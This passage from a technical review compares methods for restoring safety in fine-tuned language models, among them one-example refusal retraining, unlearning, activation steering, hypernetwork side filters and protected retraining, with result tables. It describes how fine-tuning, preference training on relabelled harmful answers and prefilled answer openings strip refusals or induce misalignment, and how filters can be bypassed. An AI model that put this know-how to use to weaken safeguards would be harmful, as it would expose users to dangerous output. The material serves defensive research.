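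The main results in these papers also leave out over-refusal, which scores on mathematics or general knowledge don't measure. This omission matters most for the strongest repairs. SafeMERGE made three models refuse more than the originals did. Li and colleagues trained their patch to give one fixed refusal to every harmful question, and they leave borderline requests to future work.

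## Repairs by brief retraining or by steering at run time

A developer can also repair a damaged model by briefly training it further on good examples. This needs no safety vector or base model, and customers of a fine-tuning service can do it through the same interface they used for the original fine-tuning. Other repairs leave the weights unchanged and act while the model runs, either by correcting its activations or by intercepting harmful prompts.

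### Reversing emergent misalignment with a few good examples

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI started with a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, training on secure code had cut the misalignment rate to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Training on health advice cut it to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to code.

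These rates come from the group's 44 open questions and strict grader. In the group's broader tests for particular kinds of misbehaviour, every kind became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 steps. The copy trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the copy trained on secure code. Examples from another field seem to have stopped the insecure coding from spreading without removing it. A developer who knows which task caused the damage should therefore retrain on correct examples of that task.

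*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good data. Just 40 good examples sharply reduced misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, but more bad data could make the re-aligned model misaligned again. A low rate of misaligned answers after retraining applies only to the prompts tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that even after training on 10,000 harmless examples, misaligned answers returned under a system prompt about coding.

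### Restoring refusals with one example

To repair weakened refusals, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) reduced the retraining set to a single example in *Safety at One Shot*. The example pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a two-sentence refusal. They trained damaged models on it for ten epochs, or ten small updates. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded. SAMSum is the harmless set of conversation summaries.

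| Model | Training data | Original | After fine-tuning | After repair | Task score, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SAMSum | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 100 harmful examples | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% | – |
| Mistral-7B | SAMSum | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% | 62.4 → 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 harmful examples | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% | – |
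| Qwen2.5-7B | SAMSum | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% | 73.9 → 73.6 |

The repair took one to two minutes on one GPU. It also worked when the harmful training data included the same security question with a harmful answer, which an attacker might add to defeat the repair.

Not just any example will do. The researchers collected 256 harmful requests, had Llama-2 refuse them, and used an algorithm to choose the refusal w that minimises

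D(original ‖ repaired with w) on harmful prompts + D(tuned ‖ repaired with w) on task prompts

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. The repaired model should behave like the original when a request is harmful and like the customer's model otherwise. When they repaired a damaged Llama-2 with refusals about specific topics instead, the results varied widely. A refusal about illegal activity left 0.6% of harmful requests succeeding, while one about malware left 16.4%. Three refusals of vaguer requests, such as how to cause damage, left 0.3% or less. A developer can reuse the published example, since the same one worked on several models. For GPT-4.1 the team needed ten examples, because OpenAI's service accepts no fewer.

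Adding more safety examples barely improved safety and noticeably lowered task scores.

### Why so little training is enough

Zhang and colleagues' explanation starts from the gradient that the refusal produces. They break each weight matrix's gradient into simple components with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and measure the share of its total size that the largest k account for:

share(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

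For Llama-3.1-8B, 20 components account for 92%. The main directions also overlap with those of the average gradient over all 256 refusals, with scores between 0.75 and 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. If every refusal pushes the weights in nearly the same few directions, a single refusal can replace the rest.

The team tested this by changing the weights along the top k directions alone:

W′ = W − αη(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ)

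where η is the learning rate and α sets the strength. Twenty directions restored refusals to roughly their earlier level. With α below about 0.8 many attacks still succeeded, and above 1.2 the model began refusing harmless requests.

The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks. In any one weight matrix, the gradient from a text of n tokens is a sum of n simple components, so a short example about cooking would also produce a concentrated gradient. The overlap between refusals is more informative, although refusals also share much of their wording. The intervention shows that a few directions are enough to restore refusal, but not that they affect only safety, which Ponkshe and colleagues dispute.

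A theorem in the paper says that the number of training steps needed grows with

r · (ℓ/μ) · log(initial excess loss / ε)

Here r is the effective number of directions in which the loss curves, ℓ is the steepest curvature, μ describes how strongly the gradient pulls towards the minimum, and ε is the excess loss that the trainer will accept. The number of weights doesn't appear, which fits the finding that Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten epochs. But the theorem assumes that r is small, so it can't explain why r is small.

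A simpler explanation is that the damaged model still recognises harmful requests and only needs to relearn how to begin its answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) supports this. Forcing damaged models to start their answers with "I'm sorry" made attacks succeed much less often, even though the phrase adds no knowledge of what is harmful. In two model families, training on ten safety examples also fully reversed the damage from training on 100 harmless examples, with little loss of most other abilities.

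### A rival team's retest

In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) tested the one-example repair while developing a competing method. They fine-tuned two chat models on 12 ordinary datasets each and measured their harmful answers to BeaverTails, a set of harmful prompts.

| Model | Harmful answers, before → after repair | Average task accuracy, before → after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 22.4% → 0.7% | 69.3% → 54.0% |
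| Qwen2-7B | 19.2% → 4.9% | 73.0% → 66.6% |

The repair again restored most refusals, but its effect on accuracy depended on the task. Llama's accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, stayed at 87.2%. On ARC, a multiple-choice science test, it fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model was probably refusing questions or ignoring the answer format.

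Aliev and colleagues had a reason to want the competing method to do poorly, and different settings might have improved its results. Even so, these losses are hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' claim that the repair causes none. Zhang and colleagues tested three tasks, and for the repaired models they reported general ability scores but no separate over-refusal rate. Before releasing a model repaired this way, a developer should measure its performance on the customer's task and how often it refuses harmless requests.

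### Which training methods damage and restore safety

A different group compared training methods in both directions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, damaged four open chat models with 390 harmful questions and answers, then tried to repair two of them. Two of their methods learn from pairs of answers to the same question, one good and one bad. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises

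−log σ(β·log[p(good)/p₀(good)] − β·log[p(bad)/p₀(bad)])

where p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, p₀ is the probability from the starting model, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength. The loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the good answer's probability and halves the bad one's, the loss falls to 0.63. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) instead combines ordinary training on the good answer with a penalty that shrinks as the odds of the good answer rise relative to the bad one. An attacker can use either method by labelling the harmful answer as good.

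The table shows the share of 1,900 harmful questions that drew an unsafe answer after each kind of damage.

| Method | What it trains | Average of four models | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | – | 28.8% | 2.2% |
| IA3 | Vectors that rescale activations | 36.0% | 2.1% |
| DPO | A LoRA, on pairs | 41.6% | 22.6% |
| AdaLoRA | A LoRA with more rank where it matters most | 50.1% | 2.4% |
| QLoRA | A LoRA on top of 4-bit weights | 54.7% | 11.0% |
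| LoRA | Two thin matrices per layer | 59.0% | 8.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 71.1% | 51.3% |
| ORPO | A LoRA, on pairs | 75.4% | 79.6% |

ORPO did more damage than full fine-tuning while training less than 1% as many weights, so the training objective can matter more than the number of weights trained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ORPO both suppresses refusals and teaches the harmful text, whereas DPO mainly suppresses refusals. They looked at which words Gemma's middle and later layers favoured for one violent question. The layers still favoured words of apology after LoRA training, but shifted to hesitant words after DPO and to harmful words such as "strangle" and "rope" after ORPO. This result fits their explanation, but one prompt is too little evidence to confirm it.

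The group repaired the models with 950 preference pairs from a public safety dataset. DPO restored safety best in Llama-3.1-8B, except when LoRA or QLoRA fine-tuning had caused the damage, but it also reduced general ability the most. The researchers think imitating safe answers word for word teaches a model their surface patterns, while comparing pairs teaches it what makes one answer safer than the other. A second dataset, with 500 pairs and fewer categories of harm, was much less effective.

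Repair sometimes made Llama less safe if DPO or IA3 had caused the damage, and the researchers leave the cause open. One likely reason is that there was less to repair. DPO had raised Llama's unsafe answers only from 35.1% to 41.5%, and IA3 to 52.0%, while LoRA and ORPO had raised them to more than 70%. Repair is also fine-tuning, so it can cause drift too. The "good" answers in a preference dataset only have to be safer than the answers they are paired with, so some may be less cautious than what the model would have said without repair. Gemma's results fit this explanation. Most of the attacks had barely affected it, and "repairing" it afterwards with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made it less safe. Developers should therefore measure the damage before they try to repair it.

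### Repeated damage and repair

Several people may modify a model on a public site in turn, so the group also attacked and repaired Llama-3.1-8B five times in a row, using ORPO each time. Both attacks and repairs tended to have less effect with each round, and the model's general ability declined modestly. With the weaker repair dataset, the first repair lowered unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%, and in later rounds the rate settled at about 77% whatever the researchers did.

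Another series of repairs used the attack's own questions with the good and bad labels swapped. This was the most effective repair, but it didn't return the model to its earlier state, and unsafe answers after repair rose gradually from round to round. The experiment covers one model and one training method, but it suggests that a developer who still has a clean checkpoint should go back to it instead of repairing the same model repeatedly.

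### Reactivating safety in reasoning models

Companies often train models to reason at length before answering, which can make them much less safe. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) studied small models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. These models gave harmful answers to 23–45% of the requests in JailbreakBench, a standard test.

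The team first checked whether the ability to refuse was still there. Showing the 8-billion-weight model examples of refusals in its prompt cut its harmful answers from 33% to 17%, although its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 88% to 77%. They then looked for the weights that reasoning uses most, scoring each by its size multiplied by the strength of the input it receives:

score = |W| · ‖X‖

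Li and colleagues set to zero the weights that ranked in the top 40% on reasoning problems but not in the top 30% on safety data. Harmful answers became much less common, while deleting 20% of the weights at random made no difference. They conclude that reasoning masks the safety mechanisms without removing them. Alternatively, the model may give less useful harmful answers because it can no longer reason well.

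Their repair, SafeReAct, uses this pruned model as a guide. It trains a LoRA on every fifth layer to minimise two distances:

‖h_new(harmful prompt) − h_pruned(harmful prompt + safety reminder)‖

‖h_new(reasoning problem) − h_old(reasoning problem)‖

where h is a layer's activation. The first distance pulls the model towards the pruned version when a prompt is harmful, and the second keeps its reasoning as it was. Training starts with all the weight on the first and ends with equal weight on both. It needs harmful prompts but no written refusals, and 300 steps on one A100 chip. It also needs no safety-trained original, which methods like Safe LoRA rely on and which the R1-distilled models in the table below lack.

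The table compares it with SafeChain, which trains on about 50,000 harmful prompts with carefully reasoned safe answers.

| Model | Harmful answers: original | SafeChain | SafeReAct | Mathematics: original | SafeChain | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 33% | 27% | 0% | 88% | 63% | 87% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 45% | 8% | 1% | 92% | 71% | 91% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% | 9% | 0% | 93% | 79% | 91% |
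| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | 23% | 7% | 0% | 94% | 81% | 94% |

These harmfulness figures probably overstate how well SafeReAct works, because the team chose how much to prune using results on JailbreakBench. On the unsafe prompts of XSTest, which they did not use to make that choice, harmful answers fell from 8–27% to 2–5%. They also measured over-refusal, which many repair papers omit. The share of harmless XSTest prompts refused rose by at most two percentage points.

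SafeReAct also made specialised models safer. It cut the rate of harmful answers from a medical model, UltraMedical, from 66% to 6%, and lowered the model's score on medical exam questions from 77% to 74%. It cut a financial model's rate of harmful answers from 47% to 3%, but Li and colleagues report no score for that model on financial tasks.

### Protecting the rest of the answer

A repair that restores only the opening of a refusal leaves the model exposed to anyone who can write the start of its answer. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to protect later tokens as well. At each position in a harmful answer, they looked for tokens that were more likely under the base model, which had no safety training, than under the safety-trained model. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. Bach and colleagues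 treated these tokens as signs that safety training was incomplete at that position.

They then train the model to copy a "teacher" that exaggerates the effect of safety training:

teacher = 1.2 · (safety-trained model's scores) − 0.2 · (base model's scores)

If the safety-trained model gives a token a score of 2 and the base model gives it 5, the teacher gives it 1.4. A penalty also lowers the scores of the 100 tokens that the base model ranks highest.

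The team fine-tuned three chat models on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset, and then applied the repair. Harmful answers fell from 25.5% to 1.0% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 24.7% to 0.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 21.4% to 0.3% in Llama-2-7B. Llama-3.1's error on Dolly rose only slightly. Its mathematics score rose above the original model's, but the repair data included school mathematics, which may explain the gain.

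When an attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer, 44.5% of attacks on the repaired model still succeeded, compared with 73.4% for Safe LoRA and 47.4% for the undamaged model. The repair therefore returned protection of later tokens to about its original level, which was poor. The same training achieved more on undamaged models, cutting successful attacks on Llama-3.1 from 90.1% to 14.8% in a test with longer prefilled openings.

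Bach and colleagues also tried making the correction while the model runs, by subtracting a multiple of the difference between the base and safety-trained models' scores before choosing each token. This cut the success rate of attacks with four prefilled tokens from 47.5% to 0.2%. But the operator must keep a second model in memory and run it for every token, so the researchers turned to training.

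### Steering a model while it runs

Steering needs no second model. The operator adds a multiple of a fixed direction to the activations at chosen layers, as *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) describes. For refusals, the operator can use the refusal direction. Wang and colleagues steered emergently misaligned models away from the toxic persona latent, and the models gave far fewer misaligned answers. They used the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, so steering can also make some answers incoherent.

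*From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey, reports that steering can control refusal across prompts and languages after learning from very few examples. It requires little computation, just one vector addition per token at each steered layer. However, applying the same steering to every request also affects harmless ones. In Arditi's work, for example, a steered Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga. The operator also needs access to activations, which customers of most commercial services don't have.

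An operator can build the steering into the weights instead of applying it at run time, but later training may weaken its effect. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited five chat models to remove refusals or shorten answers, then trained them on ordinary data. The original behaviour partly returned, although training had reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average. They didn't test an edit that restores refusals, but a developer can't assume such a repair still works just because the edit is still in the weights.

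### A safety component for each checkpoint

Aliev and colleagues' HyperSafe leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and adds a small network beside it. This network uses the model's activations to score each prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). If the score is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual.

Fine-tuning changes activations, so a side network made for one checkpoint may not suit another. Training a new one each time would be slow, and HyperSafe instead uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. Aliev and colleagues built it in three steps:

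1. They fine-tuned the original chat model on 18 ordinary datasets and trained a side network for each resulting model.
2. They recorded each model's average activation at every layer over 50 prompts from its own field, as a kind of fingerprint.
3. They trained the hypernetwork to turn a fingerprint into a working side network.

For a new checkpoint, the provider runs 50 prompts to get the fingerprint, then runs the hypernetwork once. The table shows averages over 12 datasets not used to train the hypernetwork. AdvBench and HEx-PHI are sets of harmful prompts that the researchers kept out of training.

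| Model | Harmful answers, AdvBench | Harmful answers, HEx-PHI | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 23.3% → 0.0% | 22.2% → 0.0% | 69.3% → 68.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.6% → 0.0% | 30.8% → 0.1% | 73.0% → 72.8% |

Some losses were larger than the average. Llama's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6% on news classification and from 37.8% to 34.4% on Dolly, probably because the side network blocked some harmless prompts. It blocked more of them when the fingerprint came from only ten prompts. The researchers did not run a dedicated over-refusal test.

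The side network adds 3–4% to the number of weights, or a few hundred million for models of this size. It reads the prompt once and adds no computation per token in a normal answer. By comparison, Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose safety filter, has 12 billion weights and missed 6.5% of the AdvBench prompts. Setting up the side network takes more computation than running it, since a provider has to fine-tune 18 models and train 18 side networks for each original model it offers.

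HyperSafe checks only the prompt, so it offers little protection against emergent misalignment. A user who tells Betley's insecure-code model that they are bored has sent a harmless prompt, and the side network would pass it to the misaligned model unchanged. HyperSafe also leaves the model's tendency to comply with harmful requests in place. A company that serves the model from its own machines can keep the side network on, but anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without it and get harmful answers.

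## Repairs compared under the same conditions, and what they cost

A developer can't choose between repairs by comparing their published scores. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, for example, are two widely cited ways to stop a LoRA update from weakening refusals. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, point out that the teams behind them trained different layers with different settings, asked different harmful questions and used different judges.

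*SafeTuneBed* (2025) introduced an early toolkit for running several defences on the same data with the same measures. In September 2026 the company Lexsi Labs published a wider comparison together with SafeTune, its software library of defences. The comparison covers repairs to finished models and protections that act during training.

### How much damage there was to repair

Lexsi Labs fine-tuned four chat models on up to five kinds of ordinary data, making 16 combinations of model and data. Every run used one epoch of LoRA at rank 16 with the same learning rate. It then measured refusal rates on seven sets of harmful requests, about 4,000 requests in all, and averaged the seven rates. The table gives each original model's refusal rate and the change after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

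| Model | Original | Mathematics | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fine-tuning on mathematics did little harm to any of the four models, but fine-tuning on Dolly's general instructions harmed all of them. Fine-tuning on code barely affected Qwen but removed most of the smaller Llama's refusals, so a developer can't predict the damage from the subject of the training data.

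The averages also hide large differences between tests. After medical training, the larger Llama refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests. AdvBench's scoring counts an answer as a refusal only if it opens with a standard refusal phrase, which may explain part of the gap.

Results after a single epoch may also overstate the damage in a model that a developer would use. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained four small models for five epochs and tested them after each one. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and less common later, while task accuracy was usually highest at the end. By then, both 8-billion-parameter models gave about as many harmful answers as before fine-tuning.

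### Unlearning as a repair

Lexsi Labs compared three ways to recover refusals on four of the 16 pairs. Weight editing adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned model. Protected retraining discards the fine-tuned model and repeats the fine-tuning from the original model with a safeguard. The safeguard was SafeGrad, which removes the part of each training step that conflicts with safety. Unlearning trains the fine-tuned model further to stop it from producing unwanted answers.

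The unlearning method, negative preference optimisation or NPO, resembles direct preference optimisation without the good answer. It minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + [p(bad)/p₀(bad)]^β)

where p(bad) is the probability that the model now gives an unwanted answer, p₀(bad) is the probability from the damaged model at the start, and β controls how quickly the training pressure fades. If r is the ratio of the two probabilities, the push against the answer has strength

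2r^β / (1 + r^β)

At the start, r and the strength are both 1. With β = 0.1, the strength falls to 0.67 once the answer is a thousand times less likely, and to 0.40 once it is a million times less likely. Simply maximising the training loss on bad answers would keep pushing at full strength and could make the model produce nonsense. The trainer also supplies a "retain set" of examples showing behaviour the model should keep.

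*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* describes a related repair that raises the loss on harmful inputs, using the curvature of the loss to find weight changes that maintain performance on the customer's task. The paper found that fine-tuning largely preserves the shape of the loss on harmful content, and takes this as a sign that safety behaviour has moved to less influential weights and could be recovered.

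These are the average refusal rates in the Lexsi Labs comparison:

| Model and training data | Original | After fine-tuning | Weight editing | Protected retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
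| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Weight editing recovered between 68% and 84% of the lost refusals in the three badly damaged models. In the mildly damaged model, it raised the refusal rate to 16 points above the original. Protected retraining and unlearning exceeded the original rate in all four settings.

### More refusals than the original

The smaller Llama refused 78.1% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning and 99.1% after unlearning. It seems to be refusing, rather than writing nonsense that a judge mistakes for a refusal. The 99.1% is an average over seven tests, so the model can't have scored much below 93% on any of them, including AdvBench, which counts a response as a refusal only if it contains a standard refusal phrase.

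Some of the increase may be an improvement, because the original model answered about a fifth of the harmful requests. But refusals of harmless requests may have increased too. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracked refusals of toxic prompts and of harmless prompts that look toxic, and found that the two rates consistently rose and fell together. The paper attributes over-refusal to the fact that both kinds of prompt produce similar gradients.

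Lexsi Labs scored over-refusal separately, on 1,320 harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, and rightly kept that score out of the refusal average. But the comparison of repairs gives refusal rates without over-refusal rates. It therefore shows that refusals returned and then rose well above their old level, but not whether the model still distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as it once did.

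How the library builds its safety vector helps explain the overshoot. In its worked example, the vector is the difference between the original chat model and a copy with extra training on human preferences. Adding it gives the customer's model safety training that the original never had, so a mildly damaged model receives more than it lost. Li and colleagues found the same mismatch between correction and damage when they applied RESTA to two differently damaged models.

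Task results are also incomplete where unlearning did best. Lexsi Labs had full capability measurements for only two settings, the larger Llama trained on mathematics and on legal text. In those settings, protected retraining scored 8.9 points higher on school mathematics and 10.1 points higher on law than the unrepaired model. Another method in the library, SCRUB, reduced mathematics accuracy to zero. Without the same measurements for the code models, a developer can't tell whether a model that refuses 99.1% of harmful requests can still write code.

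### Protections that work in one comparison and fail in another

The library also includes many protections published by other groups. Seven of them (LookAhead, TAR, Lisa, SPPFT, AsFT, Surgery and SAP) barely did better than ordinary fine-tuning in the company's tests. Across model families, their refusal rates were 22% or lower.

Peng and colleagues at Hunan Normal University had tested three of the same methods and found that all three reduced harmful answers. Averaged over three tasks, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 66.0% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 38.1% with Lisa, 20.2% with SPPFT and 17.6% with AsFT. The team was promoting a competing method, so it had no obvious reason to overstate how well these three worked. But accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.9% to 35.3% with Lisa, 54.7% with SPPFT and 40.4% with AsFT.

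Differences in implementation or settings could explain the conflict. Lexsi Labs wrote its own versions of the methods and documents where they differ from the originals. Some protections are also sensitive to the learning rate. In Peng's tests, the share of harmful answers with AsFT rose from 47% to 82% as the learning rate increased to 0.0001. A developer should therefore test a protection with their own model and settings before relying on it.

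Each result in the comparison comes from a single run, and Fraser and colleagues found that changing the random seed alone could move a safety score by nine points. The smaller gaps between methods may be noise, but a rise from 13.6% to 99.1% is too large to be. Lexsi Labs also sells commercial licences for the library, so it benefits if developers conclude that they need a licence.

Studies that use the same prompts can still score the answers differently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues scored models trained on Alpaca with two automated judges, one for harmful content and one for compliance, and the two sets of scores did not match. They also found that training on multiple-choice questions led some models to answer safety questions with a single letter. Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, so a repair that only restored full sentences could appear to have restored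 safety.

### A medical assistant and an overly strong edit

Lexsi Labs also tried its repairs on two models built for specific jobs. For the first, it fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. The model's score on medical exam questions hardly changed, but it began to answer questions such as how to make illegal drugs. The company then chose a suitable strength for each of three weight edits.

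| Model | Refusals, HarmBench | Refusals, AdvBench | Medical questions correct | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
| After fine-tuning | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Safety vector at strength 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA at strength 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

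SafeMERGE did best, but it recovered only about half of the refusals lost on HarmBench. RESTA slightly increased refusals on one test, reduced them on the other, and lowered medical accuracy by four points.

In a separate run, the company added a safety vector at full strength. Refusals fell to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, worse than guessing. The edit had evidently damaged the model as a whole, which would explain why adding too much of a safety vector reduced refusals. If the model was writing nonsense, the judge may also have mislabelled some of its answers, as Llama Guard did in Vishnubhotla's tests. Either way, the developer would have to discard the edited model and try again at a lower strength.

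### A lending assistant and a test too general to notice

The other model advised on credit risk. Lexsi Labs trained it on 1,035 loan decisions, which raised its decision-quality score from 0.341 to 0.524. Its general refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, a drop many developers would accept.

The tuned model did worse on adversarial questions about fair lending. It refused none of them, and 95.8% of its answers used protected characteristics such as sex or religion to justify a decision. The original model also did poorly, refusing 8.3% of the questions and using protected characteristics in 66.7% of its answers.

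A weight edit raised general refusals to 93.5%, above their original level, but reduced the share of biased answers only to 91.7%. Steering the model's early layers as it ran reduced that share further, to 83.3%, and brought fair-lending refusals back to 8.3%, without lowering decision quality. Strong steering of the later layers had badly damaged the model's usefulness.

After both repairs, the model refused 97.5% of general harmful requests, more than the original, but it also gave biased lending answers more often. A lender that checked only general refusals would have approved it. The fair-lending test was probably very small, since all its percentages are consistent with a set of 24 questions. If there were 24, the rise from 0% to 8.3% represents two refusals.

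### Protecting the training run instead

A developer who still has the training data can rerun the fine-tuning with protection instead of repairing the result. In the Lexsi Labs results, protected retraining beat weight editing on refusals in three of the four settings. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on emergent misalignment. It compares several protections on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice.

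One of these is a KL penalty, which charges the model for departing from the original's predictions:

loss = task loss + λ · D(tuned, original)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured on the customer's own training examples, and λ was 0.1.

Another protection mixes good examples into the training data. To choose them, Kaczér and colleagues compared how well aligned and misaligned models predict each candidate answer:

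score = (misaligned models' average loss − aligned model's loss) / (aligned model's loss + ε)

where ε is a small constant that stops unusually low losses from dominating the ranking. If the misaligned models have a loss of 1.5 on an answer and the aligned model has a loss of 1.0, the score is about 0.5. A high score marks an answer that a misaligned model would be unlikely to give, so training on it should counteract the misalignment. They discarded refusals, which had made the tuned models less coherent, and added the best remaining examples until they equalled 5% of the customer's data, or about 270 for a set of 5,400.

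The table averages the results for Qwen2.5-7B over the four harmful datasets. The third column of figures shows how often the model misbehaved in the field it was trained on, which here measures how well it learned its task. The last column comes from a harmless task in which the arithmetic symbols have swapped meanings. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training saying that the model is a malicious assistant, then removes it afterwards.

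| Protection | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers | Misaligned answers, trained field | Swapped arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 34.9% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Random good examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 28.5% |
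| Selected good examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 36.1% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the swapped symbols. The original model assigns the new answers almost no probability, so the penalty works against learning them. The penalty did not hurt accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language that is rare in training data, where accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty is therefore riskiest when a task contradicts what the model has already learned.

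Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning. A smaller Qwen model trained without protection improved from 66.3% to 90.7% on school mathematics, but with steering at the strength used in the table, it fell to 38.3%. With random good examples mixed in, it reached 91.3%. Selected examples gave the best overall balance in supervised training, but the team did not try them in reinforcement learning. Most of these figures come from single runs.

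Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, restrict only the internal features that seem to drive misalignment. With much the same procedure that led Wang and colleagues at OpenAI to the toxic persona latent, they picked out 20 latents in Llama-3.1-8B, using a copy misaligned by bad financial advice. For a latent that rises with misalignment, fine-tuning then carries the extra penalty

λ · max(0, z_now − z_original)²

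where z is the latent's strength. A rise from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.09λ to the loss, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.3 adds nothing. Latents that fall with misalignment get the mirror image of this penalty.

The same 20 latents worked across six training domains. At one setting of λ, misaligned answers fell by 93% on average, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the trained task fell by a relative 4.1%. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's own comparison, the method gave a better trade-off than a KL penalty, preventative steering or inoculation prompting.

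However, misalignment returned after more epochs of training, even with a strong penalty. It also returned when every layer after the monitored one was frozen. Misalignment disappeared again when the original model's activations replaced those at the monitored layer, so training had probably produced it through other features at or before that layer. Adding a penalty on newly found latents kept misalignment lower. A developer who uses this method should keep the run short and test for misalignment after each epoch.

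Peng's team designed its protection for refusals, and it restricts both weights and activations. If the columns of X are the inputs that harmful prompts send to a layer, the update ΔW should satisfy

ΔW · X ≈ 0

so that the layer responds to those prompts as before. Suppose harmful prompts vary only along the first of two input axes. The method changes an update of (3, 5) to (0, 5), which leaves the second axis free for the customer's task. A further penalty holds selected sparse-autoencoder features near their original strength on harmful prompts. For Llama-3-8B, harmful answers fell from 66.0% to 9.8%, while average task accuracy rose slightly, from 87.2% to 87.8%. The autoencoder needed about 100 million tokens of training text.

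### What each method costs

The choice of repair depends first on whether the developer has the weights and suitable reference models. For developers who have both, Lexsi Labs recommends trying a quick weight edit first and moving to Safe LoRA or unlearning if tests show that the edit isn't enough. The company based this advice on models it had damaged itself, so the order may not suit a model with an unknown history.

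Over-refusal is the side effect of these repairs that developers know least about. SafeReAct is the only method in the table with a dedicated over-refusal result, so anyone using another method will have to measure over-refusal themselves.

| Method | Time and computing | Access needed | Effect on the task | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated weight edit, medical model | 3 to 17 seconds, plus tests to choose the strength | Weights and reference models | −4.1 to +2.5 points | Not reported |
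| TRACE patch | 21 minutes on eight H800 chips to make, 0.4 seconds to apply | Weights and the original model | −2 to +1 points | Not measured |
| One-example retraining | 1 to 2 minutes on one GPU | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Almost none in the original tests; average losses of 6 and 15 points in a rival's | Not reported |
| SafeReAct | 300 steps on one A100 chip | Weights | −3 points on medical questions | Up to 2 points higher |
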